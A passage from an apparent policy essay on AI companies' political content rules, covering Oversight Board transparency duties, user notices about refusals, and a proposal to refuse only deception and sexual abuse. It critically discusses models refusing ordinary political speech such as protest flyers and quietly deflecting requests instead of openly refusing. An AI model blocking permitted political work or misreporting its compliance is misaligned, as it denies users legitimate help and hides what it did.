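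They could also publish what governments ask them to restrict. The Oversight Board recommends this as part of a broader set of duties. It wants AI companies to:

- explain how they have responded to government requests that affect a model's output, from training to release and afterwards;
- publish a policy for handling government demands that conflict with international human rights law;
- tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer, and name the jurisdiction and the restriction;
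- check for harm to human rights at every stage, including the choice of training data, and fix and report what they find;
- explain their approach to safety and risk to the businesses and governments that build on their models.

The Board bases these duties on United Nations principles under which companies should respect human rights even where local law conflicts with them. A company could do a simple human rights check before releasing a model by asking it for the same flyer about each of fifty governments and investigating any large gap between the responses.

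Social media companies already do some of this. Meta, Google and X publish information about government requests to remove content. In 2024, after a recommendation from the Board, Meta began telling users when it had removed a post because a government asked.

AI refusals are harder to explain than post removals because there may be no decision to report. Meta has a record of the request when it removes a post for a government, but a developer may not know why a model refuses if it learned to do so during training. Suzor, in *An Export We Don't Want*, writes as a member of the Board that inadequate checks, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of its findings. If so, a complete list of government requests would not explain most of these refusals.

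Governments can also apply pressure without asking for anything specific. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 about companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions". A company might quietly adjust its model after reading the proposal. The Board wants notices to cover informal pressure too, but outsiders would have to rely on the company to admit it.

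A more modest notice would avoid much of this difficulty. It could tell the user that the model had not done what she asked, that the company wasn't sure why, and that another model might help. This would turn deflections into open refusals, which could raise citizens' replacement rate with little downside. But the company would first have to detect that the answer had missed the request.

Publication would be useful mainly because journalists and researchers could see how far governments' terms differ from everyone else's. It would not protect the councillor or stop the press officer, who can use an ordinary account.

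### Refusing only deception and sexual abuse

Companies could instead drop their special limits on campaigning, persuasion and protest. Of the rules that affect politics, they would keep only those against sexual abuse and against deceiving people about who is speaking or what happened. The rules would still be uniform, but AI systems would refuse far fewer requests.

Jacob Mchangama, who directs The Future of Free Speech, argues for a similar approach in his work with Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. They judge company rules by standards from human rights law, under which a restriction should be clear, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate. A ban on protest flyers would almost certainly fail the necessity standard, because a company could stop calls to violence without it. Mchangama and his colleagues find that most company rules on disinformation are vague and don't state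 which legitimate aim they serve. A rule against deception would therefore need a narrow definition. It could cover a fabricated confession presented as real, but not a disputed claim about whether the toll road will cut traffic.

Others think the greater danger is that fakes will mislead voters. *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (IANS, 2026) reports that two Democratic lawmakers reintroduced a bill in July 2026 to ban deceptive AI-generated campaign advertising, warning that fabricated images, videos and voices increasingly threaten American elections. Clark and Lewandowsky's results partly support this concern, because if a fake still influences people who know it is fake, preventing it works better than correcting it. But an AI's refusal prevents a fake only if the maker can't get it elsewhere. A law against publishing deceptive advertisements might stop the developer more reliably,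 if lawmakers drafted it carefully enough to avoid the fate of California's law.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Neither the flyer against the toll road nor the snail videos deceive anyone, so people worried about misinformation have little reason to want models to refuse them. The forty commuters, however, deceive readers about who is speaking. A company would be more likely to catch the press officer by looking for patterns across his account than by judging each post separately, but this monitoring could also expose dissidents if a government obtained the records.

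The two sides really disagree about the student's video. She didn't intend to deceive anyone, but thousands of people believed it. A strict deception rule would make the model refuse, while a rule based on her intentions would let anyone get a realistic fake by calling it a joke. The best compromise is probably to make the video with a visible mark across the picture, since her caption disappeared when someone reposted it. The mark would spoil a joke that depended on fooling people for a few seconds, and a determined forger could still remove it. But she would keep most of her joke, and far fewer people would mistake the video for news.

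A narrow rule would cut refusals of ordinary political speech the most without requiring models to identify officials. But it would leave private people exposed to ridicule that is cruel but not deceptive, such as a thousand cartoons of a schoolteacher as a pig. Companies could borrow the distinction from *Sullivan* and limit such attacks on private people but not on office-holders. The rule would then treat all speakers alike but protect officials from mockery less than private people.
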